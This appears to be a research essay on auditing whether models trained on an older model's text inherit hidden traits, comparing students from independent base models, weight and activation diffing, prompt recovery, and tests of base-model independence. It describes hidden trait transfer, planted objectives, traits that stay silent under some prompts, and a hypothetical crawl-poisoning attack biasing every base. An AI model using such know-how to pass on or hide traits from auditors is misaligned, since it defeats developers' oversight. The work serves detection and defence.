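Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, show that a clean base helps little when the text carries the trait. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples that named the owl as an answer, then had this teacher continue 30,000 number lists. A filter kept only digits and punctuation. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the filtered lists, had it write the lists for the next fresh copy, and repeated this for ten generations. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers to questions about choosing an animal, while the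 teachers mentioned them every time. Across three such chains, students mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers in the first generation and still did so in 21.1% in the tenth.

Every student started from the same untouched weights, so only the numbers could have carried the preference forward. Unlike Thompson's alteration, the preference faded, but slowly. These rates may not be typical. The researchers picked two of the three teachers because most of their lists passed the filter, and a fourth chain ended because its teacher answered mostly in words, which the filter removed.

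The #pragma line in C is a closer parallel to hidden patterns than Thompson's attack is. It can give an instruction to one particular compiler, and compilers that don't recognise the instruction skip it. Training text from a suspect model may contain the equivalent of many such lines, except that nobody can see them. Compiling the same file with a second compiler would reveal their effect, as long as the second compiler skips them.

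### Rebuilding the old model first

DDC begins by rebuilding the parent, the compiler that supposedly made the suspect one. A fuller version of the model test would do the same:

1. Take the data and recipe that turned the old base into the old model, and apply them to an independent base. The result is a rebuilt parent.
2. Give the rebuilt parent the prompts that the old model answered, and collect its answers.
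3. Train a student on these answers, and compare it with the successor trained on the old model's answers.

In this version, the source code is the prompts and the old model's training data, instead of the old model's text. The old model is now part of the compiler, so DDC can treat it as untrusted.

Rebuilding the parent would fix a serious weakness of the simpler test. Suppose somebody tampered with the old model's weights so that it wrote warmly about a certain politician. Two students trained on its text would both learn that warmth, whatever their bases, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the tampering. The rebuilt parent wouldn't have been tampered with. If its training data doesn't favour the politician, its answers will be neutral, and so will those of a student trained on them. Comparing that student with the successor would then reveal the successor's warmth.

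The test would still miss a trait that the old model learned from its own training data, because the rebuilt parent would probably learn it too. Somebody would have to read that data, just as somebody using DDC still has to read the parent compiler's source.

The auditor also has to choose a base for the final student. If the student starts from the successor's base, the student and successor differ only in who wrote their training text, so any difference between them is easier to interpret. But a trait already present in that base would appear in both. Starting from the independent base avoids this problem but brings back all the ordinary differences between bases. The auditor could train one student from each base.

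Rebuilding the parent would take a lot of work. The developer would have to repeat all the old model's post-training on a base for which nobody had tuned the settings, then generate the successor's whole data set again. They would also need complete records of how they made the old model. Wheeler lacked such records for Fedora's copy of GCC. The rebuilt parent might also be a worse teacher than the old model, in which case the students would differ in ability as well as in any hidden trait.

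The old model may itself have learned from text written by a still older model. The rebuilt parent would then train on that text too, and could pick up any trait in it that passes between bases. Such a trait would appear on both sides of the comparison. To rule this out, the developer would have to rebuild the older model first, and keep going back until they reached data that people wrote or a model they had other reasons to trust. Vo and colleagues' ten-generation chains suggest that a trait could have started many models back, although those chains never changed base, and a change would probably have weakened the owl preference sooner.

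### Why two sound students don't match

Two uncompromised C compilers that recognise \v must give it the same meaning, because the language defines it. No standard defines how training on a list of numbers should affect which animals a model prefers, or how a model should answer most questions after training on a given set of texts, so there is no single correct student for the finished model to match.

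DDC's second compilation also removes the second compiler's influence from the final binary, but fine-tuning never removes the base model's influence from a student. Fine-tuning adjusts weights that already hold most of the model's knowledge, so two students from different bases still differ in knowledge, style and skill after identical training.

These differences can be large. On letter counting, the control student with the Qwen base scored 17.3 points higher than the one with the Nemotron base. That gap was unrelated to inheritance, but it was almost exactly as large as the gain the Qwen student inherited from its teacher. An auditor who saw only the two finished students' scores could not tell how much of the difference came from the teacher.

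Without exact equality, the model test also has to sample behaviour, and its results cover only the kinds of behaviour sampled. Two models that answer a thousand questions alike may still answer the next one differently. DDC avoids this limit because identical files behave identically on every input, so comparing the output for one pair of source files establishes what a compiler will do in all future uses.

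Wheeler's reply to Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment on independently written programs does not apply to models. He relied on DDC having only one pair of inputs and on hidden code being too intricate to arise twice by accident. In a model, any behaviour might matter, and a shared trait can be as simple as the fondness for dogs that Tang and colleagues found in students from several independent bases. The shared trait also need not be an accident, since both students read the same text and might respond to the same thing in it. The correlated failures that Knight and Leveson found are therefore a central problem for the model test.

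A model can have a trait without showing it in a particular test. Vo and colleagues trained their students with Qwen's default system prompt. When they removed that prompt, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls altogether. Yet on every question, with or without the prompt, each student's activations had shifted from the original model's in the direction of the owl-loving teachers. When the researchers added one tenth-generation student's average shift to the original model's activations, that model mentioned owls without the system prompt.

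An auditor who compared behaviour without the default prompt would have missed the trait in these students. Measuring activations detected it, but the researchers could find the right direction only because they had teachers with a known preference for owls. The measurement also relied on a shared base. Activations in two unrelated models have no common coordinates, so an auditor can't simply subtract one model's from the other's.

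### Comparing weights within one base

Students trained from the same base start with identical weights, so subtracting the base's weights from each student's shows exactly what training changed. This allows a comparison closer to DDC's comparison of files, but it requires giving up the independent base. Egan and colleagues use this method to look for a trait that nobody has named in advance.

They have one teacher write data for several unrelated tasks and fine-tune a separate copy of the base on each data set. The copies should learn different skills, but if the teacher has a hidden trait, each should acquire it to about the same degree. The method therefore looks for a change in weights that all the copies share. A plain average isn't enough, because the skills cause much larger changes than the trait does. So the researchers compute

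û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄,

where Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S measures how much the changes vary between data sets. In a simple case, this means dividing the average change along each direction by its variance.

Suppose three copies move by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 along the trait's direction, and by 1, 5 and 9 along the direction of some skill. The skill has the larger average, 5 against 1, but its variance is about 10.7, while the trait's is about 0.0067. Dividing each average by its variance gives roughly 0.5 for the skill and 150 for the trait, so the result points almost entirely towards the trait.

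In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and seven new kinds of task, the method recovered animal preferences without any labels for them. Exaggerating the change along the recovered direction made a model mention the animal in answers about other subjects, which made the preference easy to notice. Removing the change suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill. The method always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so a person still has to exaggerate the change and check how the model behaves. The method could also miss a trait that some data sets transmit much more strongly than others.

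In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) use redundancy to prevent unwanted behaviour rather than detect it. They take data sets from different sources and fine-tune one teacher on each. The teachers then generate new training text together, one token at a time, and a fresh student learns from that text. Under the simplest rule, each token gets the lowest probability that any teacher gives it, and the results are rescaled to add up to 100%. If one teacher gives a token 30% and another gives it 10%, its score before rescaling is 10%, so no teacher can push a token into the text alone.

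In one test, both data sets taught the model to end its answers with a joke, but one also carried a hidden preference for pandas and the other for eagles. The student kept the jokes, and the method suppressed the animal preferences. The teachers and the student all shared a base model, so the independence came entirely from the data.

Egan and colleagues suspect whatever all the data sets have in common, while Narang and colleagues keep it. Each approach suits its setting, because a single teacher puts its trait into everything it writes, whereas separate sources are likely to have different faults. Narang and colleagues assume that more sources teach the wanted behaviour than teach any one unwanted behaviour. A developer whose old model wrote all the successor's data can't assume this. Even if the developer split the data into several parts, the old model would have written all of them,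 and keeping what they have in common could preserve its trait along with its skills.

### What the second base needs

Like DDC's trusted compiler, the second base doesn't have to be good in general, which is an advantage for an auditor. It could be rude, out of date or biased towards a different politician and still help to expose a trait in the successor, as long as it lacks that trait and doesn't acquire it from the data the way the successor did.

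But the second base's other faults do more harm than they would in a compiler. If cT contains a backdoor that doesn't affect how it compiles the parent's source, the final files still match. If the second base is rude, its student will probably be rude too, and someone has to work out whether this difference between the students is evidence about the successor. It would be worse if the second base favoured the same politician as the successor, because that would hide the successor's bias completely.

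The base must also be able to learn whatever the successor learned, just as cT must support every feature used in the parent's source. A very weak student might fail to learn a complicated rule because the rule is too hard for it, and the rule would then look like the product of a hidden pattern. Dubiński's group addressed this by directly teaching Nemotron to count letters. An auditor who doesn't know the trait can test only the student's general ability.

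Tang and colleagues found that models differ greatly in how readily they pick up traits, so a base from another company could be more receptive to the old model's traits than the successor's own base is. That would be bad for a developer who plans to build the successor on that base, but it could be useful to an auditor. A trait that appears strongly in the second student and faintly in the successor is also a difference, and it would draw attention to something in the data that tests of the successor alone might have missed. The comparison fails when both bases pick up the trait to about the same degree.

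A defender using DDC can pick the second compiler after the attack, and an auditor can likewise pick the second base after the training text is fixed. Even a model that wrote its text to influence students could not have tailored it to a base that didn't exist at the time. But this advantage is smaller than for compilers, because an attacker has to break into each compiler separately, whereas one body of text reaches every student that trains on it. If the text carries the trait through ordinary meaning, it could work even on bases it wasn't tailored to.

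An auditor can also use several bases, as DDC's defender can use several compilers. Suppose each base has a 20% chance of acquiring a given trait from the data. A comparison with one student would then miss the trait 20% of the time. If three bases respond independently, all three acquire the trait only 0.8% of the time, and otherwise at least one of them exposes the difference. If all three respond to the same feature of the text, however, the comparison still misses the trait 20% of the time, despite the expense of training two more students.

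### Replacing the old base or checking against it

Wheeler objects that switching compilers only moves the blind trust. The same objection applies to a developer who trains the successor from a new base and discards the old one. The switch may leave some hidden traits behind, but the developer no longer has a second student that could reveal hidden traits from the new base.

The objection is weaker for models in one respect, because comparing models detects only what the tests bring out. Comparing compilers detects any difference in the files, so a defender who does it would gain very little by switching. If the tenth-generation owl students had been successors, they would have passed tests run without the default system prompt, and the preference would have gone into use with the model. A new base might have prevented much of that preference from being passed on, even if nobody knew it was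 there.

Replacement can thus protect against traits that nobody finds but may introduce new ones, while comparison can expose faults in either base, but only if somebody finds them. A developer can get some of both benefits, because the comparison already requires a student from each base. If the second student is capable enough to release, the developer can choose between the two after seeing how they differ. The developer should keep the other student available for testing, because a user may later report behaviour that the first tests did not cover.

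## How would the check be run, and what could its results show?

Two students trained on the same text from different base models will differ in many ways unrelated to the text's author. An auditor can measure those differences by also training a student from each base on neutral text, for a total of four students.

### The four students

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether training on an old model's text increases students' preference for owls. Each student answers 1,000 questions about its favourite animal. The figures below are invented and give the share of answers that name the owl.

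| Student's base | Trained on the old model's text | Trained on neutral text | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old model's base | 70% | 1% | 69 points |
| An independent base | 3% | 0% | 3 points |

The estimate is the gain on the old model's base minus the gain on the independent base:

(70 − 1) − (3 − 0) = 69 − 3 = 66 points.

The students trained on neutral text are the controls. Subtracting the independent base's gain removes the effect that the old model's text produces in both bases. The remaining 66 points are an estimate of how much of the preference depends on the student sharing the old model's base.

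The standard error of a percentage p measured on n answers is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 3% and 1,000 answers it is about 0.5 points, and for the whole estimate it is about 1.6 points, so chance in sampling the answers could not produce a difference of 66 points. But this formula understates the uncertainty because it assumes that the answers are independent. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, 1,000 answers meant 20 answers to each of 50 questions, and answers to the same question tend to be alike. The formula also leaves out variation between training runs, such as the wide spread among Feng's Qwen students when only the adapter settings changed. The auditor should therefore train each of the four students several times and use the variation across runs to judge how uncertain the estimate is.

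The neutral text should answer the same prompts and pass the same filter. In Dubiński and colleagues' letter-counting control, both students had the same 11,000 prompts, training settings and random seed, so only the model that wrote the answers differed. They knew the trait and could use a model without it, but an auditor who doesn't know the trait has to guess which model is neutral. An earlier version of the old model would write similar text, but if it already had the trait, the neutral students would pick it up too, and subtracting their results would hide it. Another company's model is less likely to share the trait, but its own style and biases would also appear as differences between the students.

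In the invented example, comparing the two students built on the old model's base is enough to reveal the preference for owls. The independent base helps the auditor sort the findings. A student trained on the old model's text may differ from its neutral counterpart in hundreds of ways, most of them visible in the text, such as longer answers or more tables. The visible differences should also appear on the independent base, so the auditor can concentrate on the few that appear only on the old model's base. If no trustworthy neutral text exists, the independent base matters more, because the auditor can compare only the two students trained on the old model's text.

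### Four possible results

| Where the trait increases | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| On both bases | The text openly teaches something the developer wanted | The text carries an unwanted trait through faint meaning or associations that both bases share |
| Only on the old model's base | The independent base is too weak to learn it, or the training settings didn't suit that base | A hidden pattern that only the old model's relatives pick up |
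| Only on the independent base | That base picks up harmless quirks easily | The old model's base already had the trait, so the text added nothing there |
| On neither | The text doesn't carry the trait | The training or the tests failed to bring it out, or both bases already had it |

The auditor should look at the raw percentages as well as the gains. If both students on the old model's base praise a certain politician in 60% of their answers, the gain on that base is zero, but a successor trained from it would still be strongly biased.

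If a trait increases only on the independent base, the estimate is negative, but that is not evidence of safety. The old model may pass on a trait to which its own base happens to respond weakly, as in some of the pairs Tang and colleagues tested.

If the trait increases only on the old model's base, the auditor by then knows what the trait is and can check whether the independent base can learn it, as Dubiński's group did with Nemotron.

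When the trait increases on neither base, the training recipe may be the reason. Developers often choose the learning rate that gives the best predictions on text held back from training. Feng and colleagues used this method with number lists from teachers that preferred cats, dolphins, owls or dogs. Students acquired the preferences for cats and dolphins, but they acquired little of the owl and dog preferences at any adapter rank, because those two needed a higher learning rate. An auditor who doesn't know the trait can't adjust the learning rate to suit it, and would have concluded that the owl and dog lists were harmless.

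The auditor can also make the comparison students unusually receptive to the teacher's traits. With 10,000 lists from a cat-loving teacher, one of Feng's students with a rank-128 adapter almost never named the cat. Adding a penalty on large adapter weights raised the rate to about 80%. Hu and colleagues found two changes that strengthened transfer in Llama 3 models that had previously shown hardly any. One was to add 16 random tokens or emojis to the student's system prompt during training and testing. The other was to train only the embedding matrix, the table that turns each token into numbers for the network. Such students show what the text can do under favourable conditions, so the auditor still has to test the actual successor.

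### How much a clean test rules out

If a trait appears in none of 1,000 answers, the 95% upper bound on its true rate p is about 0.3%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no cases, (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, is 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of answers gives a good approximation of this bound. At a rate of 0.3%, a model that answers ten million questions a day would show the trait 30,000 times a day.

Conditional habits are harder to find. Dubiński's student answered in French 23.5% of the time when the condition for that habit was met. If only one prompt in 1,000 met the condition, the overall rate would be 0.235 × 0.001 = 0.000235. By the same approximation, the auditor would need 3 ÷ 0.000235, or about 12,800 random prompts, for a 95% chance of seeing the habit once. The auditor might then dismiss a single odd answer as a glitch. An auditor who guessed the condition would need only 12 prompts that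 met it.

Better sampling can reduce the number of prompts needed. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) includes a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps and multiplies their probabilities. A one-in-a-million event, for example, might become six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues repeatedly shift sampling towards unfinished answers whose internal signals suggest that the event is coming. Both methods need a definition of the event, so they suit an auditor who already suspects a particular behaviour.

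A little extra training may also reveal a behaviour that does not show up under questioning. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), fine-tuning a small share of the weights distinguished models with a hidden behaviour from controls that differed only in lacking it, which two common methods of eliciting hidden behaviour had failed to do. The difference disappeared when too many weights were trained.

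### Looking for differences that nobody suspected

To find a trait that nobody thought of, the auditor has to collect ordinary answers from the four students and look for any consistent difference. A test that only counts mentions of owls would miss a fondness for a politician.

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared models using only their answers. They gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots, and a language model described how each pair of answers differed. The researchers grouped similar descriptions and had a model summarise each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives more dangerous advice". A judge model then checked every hypothesis on 500 new prompts. In one test, they compared Qwen2.5-7B with a copy trained on risky financial advice. The method found that the copy gave harmful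 advice, although this showed in only 3.4% of the new pairs of answers.

The method failed on a version of Google's Gemma 2 trained to assume that its user is a woman. Few of the prompts gave the model a chance to show this assumption, and it rarely did even on those. The method instead detected side effects of the training, such as shorter answers.

Using this method to compare students from different bases directly would produce a long list of ordinary differences in style. It would be better to compare the two students on each base, then test every resulting hypothesis on all four students with new prompts and repeat the 66-point calculation for each hypothesis. If the auditor tests 200 false hypotheses at the usual 5% threshold, about ten will look real by chance. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) builds statistical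 checks into the search to limit such false alarms. If the auditor has several independent bases, a technique in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) can list what is present in one model's answers but in none of the others'.

Students trained from the same base also share a vocabulary, so the auditor can compare the probabilities they assign to each token. These probabilities can differ even when the students' answers look the same. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses such differences on text unrelated to the behaviour being investigated. For models with planted biases, a single pass with no hints found words related to about a third of the biases.

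Comparing the activations of students from different bases is harder because they have no common coordinates. A crosscoder is a small network that learns such coordinates from two models' activations on the same text. It describes both sets of activations as combinations of features, each of which ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared models with different architectures, using a crosscoder that reserved some features for each model alone. In Qwen3-8B they found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, which earlier work had led them to expect. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B they found an unexpected feature that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright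 grounds.

The researchers recommend crosscoders only as a first screen. Most features reserved for one model didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and some didn't appear in every training run. The Communist Party feature appeared in all three runs with different random seeds, but a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in only two. In early tests, the method also worked poorly for comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version, so it may suit students from different bases better than students from the same one.

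In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) learned one set of features from four models of different lineages, then used it to describe a fifth. A second set of features covers whatever the first can't reproduce. They planted objectives, such as promoting an invented brand of dessert, in Mistral and Qwen models. In all six runs, the planted objective ranked first in the second set. An ordinary crosscoder failed this test on Mistral.

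An auditor would use the four reference models as independent bases. The second set would also contain many ordinary differences between model families, since the shared features reproduced Qwen's behaviour about seven times less accurately than the reference models' behaviour. To remove some of these differences, the auditor could run the student trained on neutral text through the same process and ignore whatever it shares with the suspect student. A trait that all the reference models had wouldn't stand out, because the shared features would already describe it.

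### The price of a second base

Fine-tuning the four students takes little compute compared with pretraining a new base. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, could reduce the compute needed. Many of a model's skills come from reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* estimates that distilling those skills back into the original base takes very little compute compared with the reinforcement learning itself. Distilling a pretrained base would probably also take less compute than the original pretraining run, but it is unclear how much less. For example, the essay leaves open whether distilling from GPT-4.5 could produce an equally good base with a fifth of the compute. A developer can't use the suspect model as the teacher for the new base, because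 a base trained on its outputs would no longer be independent of it.

A developer can download an open base model instead of pretraining a new one, and outsiders can run the check too. The 2026 post *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* describes a simple way to study inherited traits without a company's training pipeline. The researcher collects answers from a model with a known trait, such as Gemma 3 27B, which often expresses negative emotion, and fine-tunes a student model on them. One design choice is whether to use a student that has already had training beyond pretraining.

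Open bases are often smaller or weaker than the old model's base, so a student's failure to acquire the trait proves little. If the student does acquire it, the old model's text clearly carries the trait. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, found that hidden habits largely stopped showing up in students trained from a different base. But that base was also about a ninth the size of the original, so either difference could explain the result.

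A small-scale rehearsal would allow all four students to be the same size. The developer could pretrain two small bases that differ only in their starting weights, as Tang's group did, and put one of them through the same kind of training as the old model. This would test whether the developer's methods of writing and filtering text let planted traits through, and how much a new base reduces those traits, but not whether the real old model has a hidden trait.

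### Keeping the old base

Some defences try to block the trait while keeping the successor's old base model. Schrodi and colleagues found that paraphrasing the prompts in the training data usually suppressed transfer, as did mixing in lists from a teacher in another model family. In experiments by Prasanna and colleagues, making more passes over fewer examples greatly reduced the transfer of an animal preference, and the student still improved at mathematics. This fits Feng's finding that transfer depends on the number of different examples. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, constraining the student's training cut the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of performance on the main task.

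These methods cost much less than training a new base model, and a developer could use several at once. However, they have mostly been shown to work on simple traits in artificial data, and Prasanna's group notes that some transfer between model families survives both filtering and paraphrasing. A developer who uses them also won't learn whether the old model had a trait to pass on.

Text optimization, by contrast, can reveal the trait. An example is SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization), the September 2026 method with which Hu and colleagues recovered prompts from data. In theory, the prompt that best predicts the data is the teacher's own. Suppose a model wrote the data under prompt s*. The same model's average loss on that data under another prompt s, which measures how badly it predicts the data, is

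L(s) = H + D(s).

H comes from the randomness in the teacher's choices and is the same for every s. D(s) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's probabilities under s differ from those under s*. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise, so no prompt can do better than s*.

In an invented example, a teacher with the owl prompt starts 60% of its lists with an odd number, while the same model without the prompt does so 50% of the time. The average loss for predicting odd or even is 0.673 per list with the owl prompt and 0.693 without it. A difference of 0.02 is undetectable in any one list but easy to measure over 10,000. In the real experiments, the average loss was 0.516 under Qwen's default prompt and 0.410 under the teacher's. SALVE's prompts reached 0.437, closing about three quarters of that gap, and one of them described an assistant "with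 a profound love for cats". GPT-5.4-mini, which read examples from the data and received a score for each of its guesses, never named the animal in 20 attempts.

SALVE still worked when the researchers diluted the data with neutral number lists. It began to name the animal at about the same mixture at which students began to prefer that animal. It was much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector instead of a prompt. In about a third of those runs, the search found a prompt naming the animal but selected another that fitted the data better.

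Skills may be even harder for SALVE to detect. Dubiński and colleagues found no system prompt that matched their students at counting letters or predicting the random network's output. If no prompt can produce a skill, SALVE may have nothing accurate to find, but testing the right student could still reveal it.

An auditor could run SALVE before training any students, then measure any trait it suggests in the four students. This takes far fewer prompts than a blind search. The auditor could also run SALVE on both bases. If only the old model's base produced a prompt about owls, the signal would probably depend on that base. Hu's group didn't try this with number lists, where the same model wrote the data and searched for the prompt.

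## How much do separately trained base models have in common?

The four-student comparison works only if the second base is independent of the old one. Independence can mean several things. Two bases may share no weights and still have been trained on the same web pages, follow the same design, and give the same wrong answers to the same questions.

### Four kinds of independence

Two base models have independent weights if they come from separate initializations. They have independent data if they learned from different text, ideally from different sources. They have independent designs if they differ in architecture, tokenizer and training methods. Their resulting behaviour is independent if a mistake or odd preference in one does not make the same mistake or preference more likely in the other.

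The check requires the base models' behaviour to be independent, at least for the hidden trait. An auditor who doesn't know what that trait is has to rely on indirect evidence. Separate weights, data and designs make a shared trait less likely, and they are easier to verify than independent behaviour, provided the developers publish enough.

### Testing for shared weights

Common descent is the easiest kind of dependence to establish. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compare two models' weights and calculate how likely the resemblance would be if each model had started from its own random initialization.

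Their tests rely on the order of a network's hidden units being arbitrary. A hidden unit is one of the thousands of small calculations in a layer, each with its own weights. Swapping the third and eighth units, along with their connections, leaves the model's output unchanged. Random initialization favours no position, and ordinary training treats all positions alike. So if two models started separately, the third unit of one should be no more similar to the other's third unit than to its eighth. But a fine-tuned copy's third unit still resembles the original's, because fine-tuning adjusts units without moving them.

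The test pairs each unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the total similarity is as high as possible. It then measures how closely the pairing follows the original order. Ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. If the models are unrelated, every order is equally likely, so a perfect match would occur by chance about once in that many comparisons. Real layers have far more units, and the test combines the evidence from every layer.

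They tried the tests on 21 models with the architecture of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama. The tests identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. One of the related models, Llemma, had trained on 750 billion tokens after its line split from Llama 2, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself trained on. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2. When they trained two OLMo models on the same data with different starting weights and data orders, the tests correctly found no relationship.

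Comparing outputs is a poor way to tell whether two models share starting weights. The first Llama's token predictions were closer to Llama 2's than CodeLlama's were, even though CodeLlama is a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned for programming and the first Llama was trained from separate starting weights.

Someone who copied a model could defeat the basic test by shuffling the hidden units afterwards. Zhu's group devised another version for layers in which each unit has two sets of incoming weights. Any shuffle that preserves the output must move both sets together. The researchers match one model's units to the other's using the first set of weights, then match them again using the second. If the models are related, the two matchings should agree even after a shuffle. This version also works on models of different sizes, and it matched the layers of Llama 3.2 3B to the layers of Llama 3.1 8B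 from which Meta had made them by pruning, or cutting parts away. An auditor therefore can't assume that a smaller model's weights are independent of a larger model's.

Later tests need less computation or less information. Thakur and Khoury's *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compares weights without running the models on any text. On their benchmarks, the resulting score perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and compressed descendants from models that had only learned from another model's outputs. *modelDNA* (2026) describes a tool that samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model instead of downloading all 15 gigabytes of a typical 7-billion-parameter one. Such tools are useful because more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, have no documented parentage. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that a model's random starting weights leave a fingerprint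 that survives training.

Outsiders can't run these tests on a closed model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a method that doesn't need the other model's weights, but the developer running it needs the training data for its own model. The method therefore suits a laboratory checking whether somebody else's model descends from its own.

Passing a weight test doesn't show that a base is independent in any other sense. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent even if they learned from identical data, or if one learned from the other's outputs. A base distilled from the suspect model could pass the test and still have acquired that model's traits.

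### Seeds that turned out to be the same

Even researchers who study the effect of starting weights have been misled about them. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new training runs of small Pythia models in *PolyPythias* so that others could study the role of chance in pretraining. Each run used a different seed, the number that fixes random choices, for both the starting weights and the arrangement of the data. The collection also includes models meant to separate these two influences. EleutherAI's release page, *PolyPythias*, lists three models as differing from the original Pythia-160M only in their weight seed.

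Tang and colleagues found that this was wrong. The files saved before training contained different random weights, but by the next saved step the weights were exactly those of Pythia-160M, which suggests that something had reset them. Comparing only the files from before training would therefore have confirmed the label.

The researchers then checked whether the finished models had been trained from the reset weights. Pythia's table of token weights has spare rows for tokens that never appear in the training data. Training shrinks these rows slightly but never changes their direction, so their direction still reflects the starting weights. In all three finished models, the spare rows pointed in almost exactly the same direction as they had after the reset.

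The reset was also incomplete. The optimizer, which decides how to change the weights during training, appears to have kept a record of the first adjustment it calculated from the discarded weights. This small difference grew until the three models were about as far from Pythia-160M as models trained on its data in a different order. Although the three models shared Pythia-160M's starting weights and data order, traits passed between them and Pythia-160M much less well than between two copies of Pythia-160M. A common starting point therefore doesn't ensure that two finished models respond similarly to a teacher's data.

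Tang's group pretrained two models with new seeds to get models that differed only in their starting weights. They also retrained the original for comparison, because their hardware and software differed from the first run's. The seeds in the 45 main runs don't seem to have the same fault, since the three of those models that the researchers checked had different starting weights.

### Text from the same crawl

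Models from different companies often have separate weights, but much less often have separate training data. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, archives web pages and makes the archive public. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) examines seven of the largest open pretraining datasets, including C4, FineWeb, DCLM-Baseline and the web part of Dolma, all of which come from Common Crawl. Their creators extract the text from each page, discard pages that look unsuitable, remove duplicates and often use a trained classifier to select the best of what remains. They make different choices at each step, so the resulting datasets differ.

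Several groups have measured how much text such datasets share. *Zyda-2* (2024) combined four open datasets and removed documents that appeared in more than one, which cut about 11% of the tokens and 13% of the documents. These percentages can understate how much any two of the datasets have in common. If two datasets of 100 documents each share 20, removing the second copies cuts 10% of the combined 200 documents, although each dataset shares 20% of its documents with the other.

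The overlap also varies between pairs of datasets. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) reports that the Arabic parts of C4 and CulturaX share 9.16 billion tokens, while ArabicWeb24 and CulturaX share only 0.41 billion.

Matching whole documents can miss shared sources. The dataset mC4-en was built from crawls that include all those used for C4. Yet *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that only 0.04% of the documents in mC4-en exactly matched the text of one in C4. The researchers suspect that the two datasets format the same pages differently. A model would learn much the same thing from either version of a page.

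The OLMo models in Tang's experiments were trained on three different datasets, but all three draw on Common Crawl. Transfer between these models is therefore weak evidence about transfer between models trained on text from unrelated sources.

For commercial models, outsiders often can't measure the overlap. Developers may keep their training data secret because of copyright liability or competition, as *Blackbox Model Provenance* points out, even when they publish their weights. An auditor may know that two companies pretrained their models separately without knowing whether they used the same books, forums or news sites.

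The models themselves provide some evidence of shared data. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) ask a model 250 fixed factual questions and record which tokens its late layers favour. Models trained on the same data gave similar results, even when they came from three organizations and had different tokenizers and architectures. The similarity appeared within the first 1% of training, before the models could do the test tasks, which suggests that it came partly from the data and not only from similar ability. The method requires access to a model's internal activations, so it would work on open models whose developers keep their training data secret, but not on models available only through a website.

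A developer who wants a base with more independent data could start with the collection described in *Common Corpus* (2025), a large multilingual set of openly licensed text that goes well beyond web crawls. *Common Corpus* compares the collection with the 1,000 largest web domains in FineWeb and finds that less than 2% of the pages and 1% of the domain names appear in both. A base pretrained on such a collection might be weaker than a commercial one but could still serve for comparison.

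### How one set of pages could reach every base

An attacker could reach every base model at once through a shared crawl, a risk with no counterpart in diverse double-compiling. The attacker could publish several thousand pages about gardening, football and cookery that each praise the same politician in passing. Common Crawl would archive them, and several companies would process the archive. Their filters select for roughly the same qualities, such as complete sentences and useful information, so pages that read like good ordinary writing could pass them all. In *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, FineWeb-2 and HPLT 2.0 shared 9.19 billion tokens of Turkish, which two separate teams had kept. Removing duplicates would eliminate identical copies but not thousands of different pages with the same slant.

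Each base might then favour the politician before it was trained on any text from an older model. All four students would start with the bias, and it could be detected only from their raw percentages.

A stereotype or a popular misconception could reach all the bases in the same way without an attacker. Shared text may also teach the bases the same associations, such as the one between cats and the number nine, so their students could respond alike to an old model's number lists.

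### Making the same mistakes

Even models that share data and design behave quite differently when they start from different seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues compared such models' answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, a score that is 0 when two models agree as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa stayed at about 0.5 for most of training. If chance agreement is 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means the models agree on 62.5% of questions.

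Seeds also affect how a model writes. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers could distinguish text from models trained on identical data with different seeds, mainly by how often particular words appeared. The starting weights strongly influenced the models' writing early in training, but this influence faded as the models saw more of the same data. This fits the idea that the patterns unique to a network come from its own history, and that training on shared text makes separate networks more alike.

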